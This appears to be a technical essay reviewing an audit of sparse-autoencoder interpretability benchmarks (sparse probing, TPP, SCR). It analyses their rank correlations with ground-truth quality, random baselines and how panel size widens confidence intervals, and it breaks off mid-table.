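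TPP uses 60 groups of four sibling features from the lowest level of the trees. The siblings stand in for related professions. SCR needs a target feature and a spurious feature that sometimes occur together and sometimes apart. Chanin drew the two from different trees and kept a pair only if each of the four combinations of present and absent appeared at least 100 times in 60,000 vectors. That left 9, 11 and 12 pairs under the three task-generation seeds, so the SCR results are based on far fewer tasks than the probing results.

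Half of the TPP groups and some of the probing tasks are negative controls that use out-of-sae features, which an SAE of this width should not have learned. If a score also correlates with SAE quality on these features, it probably reflects something other than how well the SAE learned them. SCR has no such control because out-of-sae features fire together too rarely.

The control is cleaner for TPP than for probing. Every out-of-sae feature inside a tree has a parent among the 4,096 common features, and the parent fires whenever the child does. A good latent for the parent therefore helps a probe detect the child, so a modest positive correlation on these probing tasks would not indicate a fault in the benchmark. The same explanation would not work for TPP, because the four siblings in a group share one parent, and a latent for that parent doesn't help tell them apart.

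### The success rule

Chanin's rule that a benchmark need only agree with either GT-MCC or GT-F1 is lenient, so passing is best treated as a minimum requirement. The rule sets no minimum for rho, gives every benchmark two chances to pass, and doesn't penalize a strong negative correlation with the other measure. For example, TPP with 500 latents zeroed would pass because its correlation with GT-MCC is +0.60, even though its correlation with GT-F1 is −0.49.

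### Sparse probing

| Probing tasks | GT-MCC, k = 1 | GT-MCC, k = 4 | GT-MCC, k = 16 | GT-F1, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, in-sae | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Combination, in-sae | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Combination, mixed | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Single feature, out-of-sae | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Combination, out-of-sae | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.53 |

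At $k=16$, which Chanin treats as the canonical setting for these tasks, rho against GT-MCC ranges from +0.49 to +0.87 on the in-sae and mixed tasks. If score and quality followed a joint normal distribution, probing would order roughly 67% to 84% of SAE pairs correctly. That is useful, but at the lower end a developer comparing two SAEs would pick the worse one about one time in three.

Probing scores correlate more strongly with GT-MCC than with GT-F1, which seems odd at first because probing ignores the decoder. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so extra firings barely lower its score, and they barely lower GT-MCC either.

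The weakest positive correlation, +0.49, comes from the tasks with the least room for improvement. With 16 latents to read, almost every trained SAE scores above 0.99 on single in-sae features, so the ranking depends on differences of a few thousandths. Combinations are harder to detect, which probably explains why they give the highest correlations.

The choice of $k=16$ matters because SAEBench's headline probing scores use one, two or five latents. The correlations at $k=1$ and $k=4$ are closer to what people report. They are also respectable, from +0.48 to +0.76, but they probably come from a smaller panel, as explained below.

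On the negative controls, the correlations with GT-MCC at $k=16$ are fairly close to zero, as they should be, but those with GT-F1 are clearly negative. Perhaps latents that fire too often carry some information about features they aren't meant to represent, which would help a probe and hurt GT-F1. The near-zero result for GT-MCC also depends on the data. In two variants of the synthetic model, which Chanin tested on small panels, the correlation with GT-MCC for single out-of-sae features was about +0.7.

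### TPP and SCR

| Benchmark and tasks | GT-MCC, N = 10 | GT-MCC, N = 100 | GT-MCC, N = 500 | GT-F1, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, in-sae | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 | −0.69 |
| TPP, out-of-sae | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 | −0.03 |
| SCR, in-sae | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | +0.41 |

With ten latents zeroed, TPP is uncorrelated with GT-MCC on the features it is supposed to test. It is negatively correlated with GT-F1, meaning that the SAEs whose latents fire most accurately tend to get the lowest TPP scores.

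TPP also agrees better with GT-MCC on out-of-sae features than on in-sae ones at all three values of $N$. An SAE of this width should have no latents devoted to the out-of-sae siblings, so it can separate them only through latents that blend several features. Chanin suggests that TPP is detecting this mixing, but notes that the pattern varies a lot between versions of the synthetic data.

SCR's correlation with GT-MCC changes sign as $N$ grows. At $N=10$ it is +0.65, higher than the +0.49 for single-feature probing at $k=16$, and SCR's correlation with GT-F1 is also positive, so these results alone would favor keeping SCR. But rho is −0.31 at $N=50$ and −0.64 at $N=500$. Under the same normal assumption as before, choosing the SAE with the better SCR score at $N=500$ would mean choosing the worse of two SAEs nearly three times in four.

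The oracle may rank below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at $N=10$ because the procedure zeroes a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, a spurious feature occupies exactly one latent, or two when the task defines it as "either of two features". The procedure still zeroes ten, and zeroing the other eight or nine can only do harm or have no effect. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose nothing it needed. At $N=500$ the procedure zeroes an eighth of the dictionary, which would damage a good SAE even more. This explanation would account for both the oracle's low rank and the change of sign, but Chanin does not test it.

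SCR's correlation with GT-MCC also depends on less obvious settings. With the controls and the oracle included and a single task-generation seed, the correlation is +0.79 when the internal probe trains on batches of 16 examples, SAEBench's default, and +0.54 with batches of 64. It can also disappear with a different synthetic model, as it did on one panel of five trained SAEs, where it was −0.10.

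### Two panels in one table

The correlations in these two tables come from one table in Chanin's paper, which does not give the number of SAEs used for each column. The columns almost certainly do not all use the same panel.

The values for probing at $k=16$ and for TPP and SCR at $N=10$ match, to the second decimal, those that Chanin lists in an appendix for the 35 trained SAEs, averaged over three seeds. According to the captions of the appendix plots, most other settings use a sub-panel of 15 SAEs with three L0 levels (15, 25 and 45) instead of seven, but SCR at $N=50$ and $N=500$ uses all 35. For a plot based on one seed, the caption gives +0.60 as the top of the range for TPP on in-sae features, the same value as in the main table for $N=500$.

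The correlations for single-feature probing at $k=1$ and $k=4$, TPP at $N=100$ and $N=500$, and SCR at $N=100$ appear to use 15 SAEs, and at least some of them use one seed. The sign change in the SCR correlation between $N=10$ and $N=500$ still holds, because both values use all 35 SAEs. The rise in the TPP correlation from −0.03 to +0.60 is less reliable, since the panel and probably the number of seeds changed along with $N$. For the same reason, saturation may not fully explain the drop in the single-feature probing correlation from +0.76 at $k=4$ to +0.49 at $k=16$.

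### Scores that fall during training

Some of the evidence against TPP and SCR doesn't depend on ground truth. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, each with an L0 of 50 or 100, for 1.5 billion tokens each, and ran SAEBench on 28 checkpoints of each. A sound measure of quality should mostly go up as training continues, and sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL's disentanglement score did.

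With 50 or more latents zeroed, both TPP and SCR fell during training in all four SAEs. SCR also fell at $N=10$ in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper slope implies a loss of about 0.09 over the run after the warm-up period, which Chanin excludes. Chanin estimates that a gap of 0.031 between two SCR scores at this setting is large enough to be reliable. A researcher using the benchmark's standard setting on a standard architecture would therefore conclude that training had made the SAE worse.

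TPP scores rose with training for all four SAEs at $N=10$ and for three of the four at $N=20$, the value SAEBench mainly reports, although the introduction to Chanin's paper says that TPP gets worse with training at canonical settings. The problem with TPP at small $N$ is that it barely separates the SAEs. At $N=10$, the spread between the four SAEs was only slightly larger than the jitter from one checkpoint to the next.

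TPP does not convincingly pass both tests at any value of $N$ in the audit. At $N=10$ it rises with training but does not track GT-MCC. It does track GT-MCC at $N=500$, but it falls with training.

The training test assumes that an SAE's latents keep improving during training, but nobody measured this against known features at each checkpoint. Reconstruction could improve while some latents get worse, for example through feature absorption. Still, scores on four benchmarks with quite different procedures rose together, so it is more likely that TPP and SCR at large $N$ are wrong than that all the others are.

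Chanin recommends avoiding both scores. This seems right for TPP at any setting. SCR has a decent correlation at $N=10$, and the better reason to avoid it is that a change in $N$ that ought to be harmless can reverse its results. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit, still evaluates SAEs with both scores, at values of $N$ from 2 to 100.

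### The benchmarks without a ground-truth test

Autointerp and RAVEL had no ground-truth test because they need real text or a language model. The sae-probes benchmark had none either, and the table of correlations has no row for it. Chanin calls it the most reliable benchmark in the audit and recommends it for its low noise, its ability to separate SAEs during training, and its resemblance to ordinary sparse probing.

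That resemblance is limited. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new SAE design beats the available baselines on SAEBench's original probing tasks, at two layers and two sparsity levels. On the 113 datasets behind sae-probes, the same design improves on the baselines only marginally. If the two versions can give such different results for a new design, a good rank correlation for one is weak evidence about the other.

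### Random baselines

A different kind of test compares trained SAEs with SAEs that should be bad. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B with some components held at or near random values:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
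- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If benchmark scores reflect learned features, ordinary SAEs should beat all of these easily. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an L0 of 160 and three seeds, the averages were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
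|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On single-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.5, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. Random decoder directions thus kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. On autointerp, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by luck.

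Their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little generous, because they pick the best baseline separately for each benchmark. The frozen-decoder SAE, for example, does very well on probing but is far behind on RAVEL. The gaps are also wider elsewhere, such as on single-latent probing at layer 19, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.806 and the best baseline scores 0.758. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons, even with only three seeds.

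The frozen decoder is also a weak control for this benchmark, because sparse probing uses only the encoder, which is fully trained in this baseline. The random directions also share the covariance of real activations, so they are not purely random. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and the gap there is 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the frozen decoder. It still keeps more than 60% of the advantage over chance, which is a lot for latents whose directions were fixed before training.

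Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and widely varying firing rates. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. On real activations, explained variance separated trained SAEs from the baselines in all 30 comparisons. Explained variance is therefore the best score for telling whether an SAE was free to train, but it does not show whether the SAE found the right features.

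### Correct rankings and random baselines

Chanin's results for probing and those of Korznikov and colleagues can both be true, although they look contradictory. A rank correlation over trained SAEs depends only on their order, while the comparison with a baseline depends on how the whole group scores relative to an SAE that learned little.

Suppose five trained SAEs have probing accuracies of 0.74, 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, in the correct order of quality, so rho is 1. A random baseline with an accuracy of 0.725 would beat three of them. Adding it to the panel, with last place as its correct rank, would lower rho to 0.66. The same mistake would lower rho much less in a larger panel. If a benchmark ranked 35 trained SAEs perfectly and put one worthless SAE in the middle, rho would still be 0.96.

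One would expect this if a probing score depended partly on the number of latents and partly on how well they match real features. For SAEs of the same width, the contribution from the number of latents would be roughly constant and would not affect the ranking. All of Chanin's synthetic SAEs have 4,096 latents, so the panel cannot show whether probing would favour a wide, mediocre SAE over a narrow, good one.

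A benchmark score can also drop when an SAE's weights are randomized, even if the benchmark fails to rank trained SAEs correctly. Chanin replaced the weights of a published Gemma SAE with random ones, adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same, and ran all six benchmarks on it. TPP at $N=10$, which failed to rank trained SAEs by GT-MCC on the synthetic panel, dropped from 0.046 to 0.002. This drop is less conclusive than Chanin implies, because the original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across seeds. SCR's drop from 0.208 to about zero is much clearer.

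In the same test, sparse probing with five latents dropped from 0.858 to 0.744, and autointerp from 0.790 to 0.694. Both drops are large compared with the noise. Baselines with entirely random weights scored lower than trained SAEs on every benchmark in the audit. For those baselines, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) goes too far in concluding from this literature that current tools cannot tell a trained SAE from a matched baseline. The conclusion is closer to the truth for baselines that are random in one part and trained in the rest, which are a more demanding comparison.

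Other tests suggest that the weakness comes partly from using probe accuracy as the measure. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE latents to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. A probe on the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one on random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed (interval −1.2 to +4.9). The SAE's lead was clearer when individual latents were matched to attributes that people had marked in trial documents, where its F1 was 0.18 higher (interval 0.14 to 0.22). A probe can combine many poor latents into a good prediction, but this does not raise the F1 score, which is based on matching latents one at a time.

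Randomising the SAE and randomising the language model under it control for different sources of apparent interpretability, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get autointerp scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. This result matters most for autointerp, because no ground-truth correlation is available to offset it.

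Adding frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder SAEs to the synthetic panel would connect the two lines of evidence directly. A frozen random decoder would have a GT-MCC near the floor of about 0.15, far below the 0.56 of the worst trained SAE, so a benchmark that tracks GT-MCC should rank it last. Chanin's controls do not include such an SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues ran their frozen baselines only on real activations.

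## How far the coefficient moves on a small panel

The correlations in Chanin's audit come from panels of 35, apparently 15, and 5 trained SAEs, and a rho from five SAEs is far less certain than a rho from 35. To isolate the effect of panel size, this section treats the SAEs on a panel as independent draws from a large population of SAEs that someone might train. SAEs on real panels aren't fully independent, since many share an architecture. The rho from the five synthetic SAEs describes those five exactly, but a benchmark audit is meant to apply to other SAEs too, so here a panel's rho is treated as an estimate of the rho for the whole population.

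Arithmetic alone shows how fragile a small panel is. Suppose a benchmark ranks $n$ SAEs perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Every other SAE moves down one place, and the formula for rho gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

If a benchmark ranks the best SAE last but keeps the others in the correct order, the Spearman coefficient is 0.83 with 35 SAEs, 0.63 with 15, and exactly 0 with five. On a panel of five, one misjudged SAE can therefore turn a perfect correlation into no correlation.

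### Counting the orders

If a benchmark's scores had nothing to do with quality, every order of the SAEs would be equally likely. The chance of a given value of rho would then be the number of orders that produce it divided by the number of possible orders.

Four SAEs can be ranked in 24 orders. One order matches the true ranking (rho 1.0), three swap a single pair of neighbours (0.8), and one swaps both the top pair and the bottom pair (0.6). Four orders give 0.4, two give 0.2 and two give 0. The negative values mirror the positive ones, for 11 possible values in all. A perfect match or a perfect reversal occurs in 2 of the 24 orders, so even a rho of 1.0 has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, and no result from four SAEs can reach the usual 5% threshold. A rho of at least 0.8 in either direction occurs by chance one time in three.

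Five SAEs can be ranked in 120 orders, and rho moves in steps of 0.1. XYZ Homework's *Rank Randomization for Association*, a textbook page, works through the case of rho = 0.90. Only the perfect order gives a higher rho, and four orders give 0.90, one for each swap of neighbours. The one-sided p-value is therefore 5/120, or 0.042, and the two-sided value is 0.083. A two-sided test is right here because finding that a benchmark ranks SAEs backwards matters as much as finding that it ranks them correctly. At the 0.05 level, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal passes this test, with a p-value of 0.017.

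The threshold then falls quickly as the panel grows. According to a table from the University of Washington, rho has to reach 0.886 with six SAEs, 0.786 with seven, 0.648 with ten and 0.525 with fifteen. The invented six-SAE benchmark from earlier, which swapped two pairs of neighbours, has a rho equal to the six-SAE threshold. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders give a rho at least that high.

Slightly larger panels require software. For ten SAEs, StatsDirect's *Spearman's Rho and Hotelling-Pabst T distribution* counts 62,872 orders out of 3,628,800 with a rho of 0.685 or more, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035. An R package on CRAN (2022) stores the exact distribution for panels of up to 22 SAEs.

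The same counting gives a standard error. UCLA's *Distribution of Spearman's Rho* states the variance of the sum of squared rank differences when all orders are equally likely: $n^2(n+1)^2(n-1)/36$. Since rho is 1 minus that sum times $6/(n(n^2-1))$, almost everything cancels:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho)=\left(\frac{6}{n(n^2-1)}\right)^2\cdot\frac{n^2(n+1)^2(n-1)}{36}=\frac{1}{n-1}$$

When two rankings have no association, the standard error of Spearman's coefficient is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.50 for five SAEs.

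### Intervals for a correlation that is not zero

A p-value only tests whether the population rho could be zero. A developer usually wants to know which values are plausible, and that takes an interval. The usual method starts with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and +1, where rho has little room left to vary:

$$\zeta=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad \text{SE}(\zeta)=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

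The standard error is the one that Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed for Spearman's coefficient. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below $\zeta$ to 1.96 above it, and the inverse transformation turns the two limits back into values of rho. These are the results for five panel sizes, calculated here with that formula:

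| SAEs | SE if no association | Interval for rho = 0.3 | Interval for rho = 0.6 | Interval for rho = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.80 to 0.94 | −0.67 to 0.98 | −0.17 to 0.996 |
| 9 | 0.35 | −0.47 to 0.81 | −0.17 to 0.92 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.27 | −0.26 to 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.86 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| 35 | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| 48 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.77 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

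Confidence intervals are narrower for high correlations, so a panel of 15 is enough to show that an excellent benchmark is good, but we can learn little from it about a mediocre one. Increasing the panel from 35 SAEs to 48 barely narrows the interval.

The formula is least reliable for the smallest SAE panels. Bonett and Wright derived it for data that are jointly normal, or that an order-preserving change of scale would make so. They simulated samples of 20 to 200. Their intervals did very well at 20, containing the true value in 94.0% to 95.8% of samples, but they tested nothing smaller. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, object that a 2002 study had already shown approximations of this type to be inaccurate. They instead derive variances that researchers can estimate from the data. This is better in principle, but it relies on large-sample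 theory, and five SAEs are not a large sample.

With three SAEs the formula divides by zero. When rho is exactly 1, $\zeta$ is infinite and the formula gives no interval, even though an imperfect benchmark can rank five SAEs perfectly. Exact counting can settle only whether a result is distinguishable from zero correlation, and the formula agrees with it for five and six SAEs. With five, the interval includes zero for every result short of a perfect match or reversal. With six, it excludes zero when rho is 0.886 or higher. The intervals for five SAEs are therefore a fair guide to how little such a panel can establish, but their limits are only approximate.

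*The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found similarly wide intervals in simulations with discrete data. For samples of ten with a true correlation of up to 0.5, the 95% intervals averaged more than 1 in length under nearly every method tried. The formula above gives a length of 1.10 for ten SAEs and a rho of 0.5.

Software may be part of the reason papers rarely print such intervals. Pohle and colleagues point out that the standard correlation test in R, a widely used statistics language, returns a confidence interval for Pearson's coefficient but only a p-value for Spearman's.

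### How many SAEs a panel needs

Bonett and Wright also rearranged the formula to find the panel size that gives an interval of a chosen width. The last two columns below are theirs, and the column for a width of 0.5 is calculated here in the same way. All are for 95% intervals.

| Expected rho | Width 0.5 | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 149 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 111 | 246 |
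| 0.7 | 25 | 60 | 129 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 27 |

An interval of width 0.5 is too wide to separate a rho of 0.3 from one of 0.7, yet even that width requires 42 SAEs if the true rho is about 0.5. Chanin's main panel of 35 SAEs reaches a width of 0.3 only if rho is around 0.8.

Comparing two benchmarks can take many more SAEs than testing one. On the main panel, SCR at $N=10$ has a rho of +0.65 with GT-MCC, and single-feature probing at $k=16$ has +0.49. If those were the true values, and each benchmark were tested on a separate panel, each panel would need more than 300 SAEs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both benchmarks on the same SAEs, as Chanin did, can reduce the number, because an unusual SAE may affect both results in the same direction. But 35 SAEs are still too few to show that SCR at $N=10$ tracks GT-MCC better than probing at $k=16$ does.

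### From +0.90 to −0.10

To find out whether the main results depended on one set of synthetic data, Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the model. One variant makes the strength of a firing feature vary more, with a standard deviation 2.5 times as large. The other two multiply every feature's firing rate by 0.5 or by 1.5. For each variant Chanin trained five new SAEs and used one task-generation seed. The correlations with GT-MCC over the five trained SAEs were:

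| Benchmark | Strength spread × 2.5 | Firing rate × 0.5 | Firing rate × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single in-sae feature, k = 16 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| TPP, out-of-sae, N = 10 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

The audit's discussion cites the swing in the last row, from +0.90 to −0.10, as one of the reasons to avoid SCR.

A coefficient of +0.90 means that SCR swapped one pair of neighbours, and −0.10 means that its order was close to random. The intervals calculated here show that two panels of five give little information about the difference. For +0.90, $\zeta$ is 1.472 with a standard error of 0.838, so the limits are −0.171 and 3.115, or −0.17 and 0.996 as values of rho. For −0.10, $\zeta$ is −0.100 with a standard error of 0.709, and the interval runs from −0.90 to 0.86 in rho. The two intervals overlap over most of their length.

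A direct test of the difference divides the gap in $\zeta$ by its combined standard error:

$$\frac{1.472-(-0.100)}{\sqrt{0.838^2+0.709^2}}=\frac{1.573}{1.098}\approx 1.43$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.15. Comparing the −0.10 with the main panel's +0.65 instead gives a p-value of about 0.23.

The formula is unreliable for panels this small, so we check its result by exact counting, which is again our own calculation. We list all 120 orders of five SAEs and make those closer to the true ranking more likely, by multiplying an order's weight by a fixed factor for every 0.1 that its rho falls below 1. A factor of 1 makes every order equally likely, which represents a useless benchmark, and smaller factors represent better ones. We then calculate how often two panels drawn from the same distribution have rhos that differ by 1.0 or more, as +0.90 and −0.10 do.

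| Factor | Average rho | Gap of 1.0 or more between two panels | Gap of 1.0 or more between the highest and lowest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19% | 41% |
| 0.837 | 0.40 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 6% | 13% |

The middle row assumes the midpoint of the two disputed values, and its 12% is close to the p-value of 0.15. The bottom row is the hardest on the noise explanation. It corresponds to a population rho of 0.65, the value from the main panel, because small panels understate a positive correlation on average. As *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) explains, the expected value of a sample's rho depends on Kendall's tau in the population as well as on rho:

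$$E(\hat\rho)=\frac{3\tau+(n-2)\rho}{n+1}$$

For normal data with a rho of 0.65, tau is about 0.47, and the expected value with five SAEs is 0.56.

The last column is the fairest comparison because +0.90 and −0.10 are the highest and lowest of three results, and nobody chose those two variants in advance. Even in the bottom row, a gap this large would appear about one time in eight if the true correlation were the same for every variant. The gap is a reason to suspect that SCR depends on the data, but it isn't proof.

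The first row of the variant table is a reason for extra caution, because the coefficient for probing varies as much as the one for SCR, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 mostly to how GT-MCC rises and falls with L0 on that variant, and does not count it as a failure of probing. That may be correct, but panel noise could also explain it, and the −0.10 for SCR might likewise not reflect a failure of SCR. Only two of the nine values in the table pass the 5% threshold, and one of them is for out-of-sae TPP, a negative control.

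One comparison in the table does count against SCR. On the variant with more frequent firing, probing put the same five SAEs in perfect order, while SCR put them in the wrong order. Since probing could rank these SAEs, an unlucky choice of panel cannot fully explain SCR's failure.

### Two sources of noise

Chanin anticipates part of this objection. The appendix on the variants acknowledges that a rho from so few SAEs is sensitive to noise, but argues that rankings are stable within each variant, that the results reflect real differences in the population correlation, and that task-sampling noise could not explain a swing of this size. In the limitations section, Chanin is more cautious and grants that with one seed per variant, the swing combines real differences between the variants with noise from the choice of tasks.

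The coefficient is subject to two kinds of noise. The first comes from the choice of tasks. A new task-generation seed would change the few SCR tasks but not the five SAEs, and might shift the SAEs' scores enough to reorder them. More tasks or more seeds reduce this noise. The second comes from the choice of SAEs. Even if Chanin had used unlimited tasks, so that the five SCR scores were exact, five other SAEs trained on the same variant might give a quite different coefficient. Only more SAEs reduce this noise, and all the intervals above describe it alone. So Chanin may be right that the choice of tasks cannot explain the swing, and that rankings would hold up under new tasks, but this would not rule out the choice of SAEs as the explanation.

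Other benchmark studies usually examine one kind or the other. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain text, holds its panel of 445 machine-learning pipelines fixed and tests how their ranking depends on the tables. It ranks the pipelines on two separate subsets of the tables and measures how well the rankings agree as the subsets grow. With so many pipelines, the choice of panel hardly matters, and nearly all the disagreement comes from the choice of tables.

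Task noise can be large on a small panel as well. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, compares how 12 models rank on the benchmark with how they rank on real changes. Rho is 0.92, but leaving out two changes at US banks lowers it to 0.73 for the same 12 models. That is close to 0.67, the lower limit from the Bonett and Wright formula, which accounts only for the choice of models.

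Chanin could have trained more SAEs with little extra compute. With seven SAEs per variant, the same two values would have differed significantly in a simple two-panel test. Eleven per variant would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Chanin reports that a synthetic SAE trains in 20 to 30 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI chip, so training six more on each of three variants would have taken about six to nine hours. The audit's evaluations of training checkpoints alone took 500 to 650 hours.

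### Which results hold up with 35 SAEs

The case against SCR does not depend on the variants. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated for this report, for some of the correlations with GT-MCC on the main panel. Chanin does not state the number of SAEs in the last row, but it is likely 15.

| Benchmark and setting | SAEs | Rho | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, combination, in-sae, k = 16 | 35 | +0.87 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
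| Probing, single feature, in-sae, k = 16 | 35 | +0.49 | 0.17 to 0.72 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 35 | +0.65 | 0.37 to 0.82 |
| SCR, N = 50 | 35 | −0.31 | −0.59 to 0.03 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 35 | −0.64 | −0.81 to −0.36 |
| TPP, in-sae, N = 10 | 35 | −0.03 | −0.36 to 0.31 |
| TPP, in-sae, N = 500 | 15 | +0.60 | 0.08 to 0.86 |

The coefficient of −0.64 for SCR at $N=500$ is clearly below zero, and its interval is far from the one for $N=10$. Panel size cannot explain that reversal, which is much stronger evidence than the swing between the variants, although the two gaps are similar (1.29 and 1.00).

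Chanin also says that SCR is negatively correlated with quality from $N=50$ upward, but the interval at $N=50$ just includes zero, so the negative correlation is less certain there. For TPP at $N=10$, the data rule out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one of about 0.3. The positive result for TPP at $N=500$ is compatible with almost any correlation from zero to very strong.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because 35 SAEs from five architectures carry less information than 35 independent ones.

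### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

The formulas describe an ideal population, but researchers have also measured the effect of panel size directly, by dropping models from real leaderboards. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) collected results for over 200 language models on more than 40 benchmarks. Developers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models similarly to an established one. To test how far that agreement depends on the choice of models, Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of models and computed Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks for each subset.

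With the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of tau across draws approached 0.25. Tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included, so a developer could have reported either moderate or nearly perfect agreement without doing anything wrong.

Theory predicts roughly this much variation. Bonett and Wright also give a version of the formula above for Kendall's tau. For six models and a tau of 0.7, a typical value for these benchmarks, the standard error is 0.24. The measured variation probably understates the real uncertainty for larger subsets, because larger subsets drawn from one fixed pool have more models in common.

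Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality. In their tests, following this advice on model selection cut the standard deviation of the agreement from 0.31 to 0.20. Also following their recommendations on the reference benchmark and the choice of measure cut it to 0.10. They have released a software package, BenchBench, that applies all three recommendations.

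Ten SAEs is better treated as a minimum than as a target, because with ten SAEs and an observed rho of 0.6, the approximate confidence interval is −0.11 to 0.90. The variant panels in Chanin's audit have five SAEs each.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) cite this recommendation in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* to explain why they compared nine published tests of persuasiveness on 15 language models. They calculate in advance that the standard error of rho would be about 0.27 if two tests were unrelated, and conclude that 15 models are enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, which is about right for a panel of this size. The eight tests they considered reliable had an average rho of only 0.25 with one another. For a single pair of tests, a rho of 0.25 from 15 models would mean very little, since the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.68. An average over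 28 pairs is firmer evidence, but less firm than 28 independent results would be, because every pair uses the same 15 models.

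## How the choice of autoencoders shapes the result

A rank correlation depends on both the benchmark and the panel of SAEs. Swapping some of the SAEs can move rho from zero to above 0.8 without any change to the benchmark, and a larger panel with the same mix of SAEs does not remove this dependence.

### Adding an oracle and broken SAEs

Suppose a benchmark is useless for ordering five trained SAEs, so that their rho is 0. By the shortcut formula, their squared rank differences add up to 20, because 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. Now add three broken SAEs, which the benchmark and the true quality both rank last and in the same order, and an oracle, which both rank first. Each trained SAE moves down one place in both rankings, so its rank difference does not change, and the four newcomers have differences of zero. The sum is still 20, but $n$ is now 9:

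$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 20}{9\times 80}=0.83$$

Even a benchmark that ranked the five trained SAEs backwards would get 0.67. More generally, if $m$ trained SAEs have a correlation of $\rho_t$ and all the other members of a panel of $n$ sit correctly at the two ends, then

$$\rho_{\text{full}}=1-(1-\rho_t)\,\frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The fraction is 1/6 on Chanin's variant panels, where five of the nine SAEs are trained, and 0.72 on the main panel, where 35 of the 39 are. The four extremes, three controls and one oracle, are the same on both, but they therefore affect the correlation much more on the variant panels. With ten well-placed extremes instead of four, the useless benchmark would reach 0.96 on a variant panel.

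For the benchmarks where the audit gives both coefficients, the table shows the correlation with GT-MCC over the full panel ("all") and over the trained SAEs alone ("trained"). Probing is for single in-sae features at $k=16$, TPP is for out-of-sae features at $N=10$, and SCR is also at $N=10$.

| Panel | Probing, all | Probing, trained | TPP, all | TPP, trained | SCR, all | SCR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
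| Main panel | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.42 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
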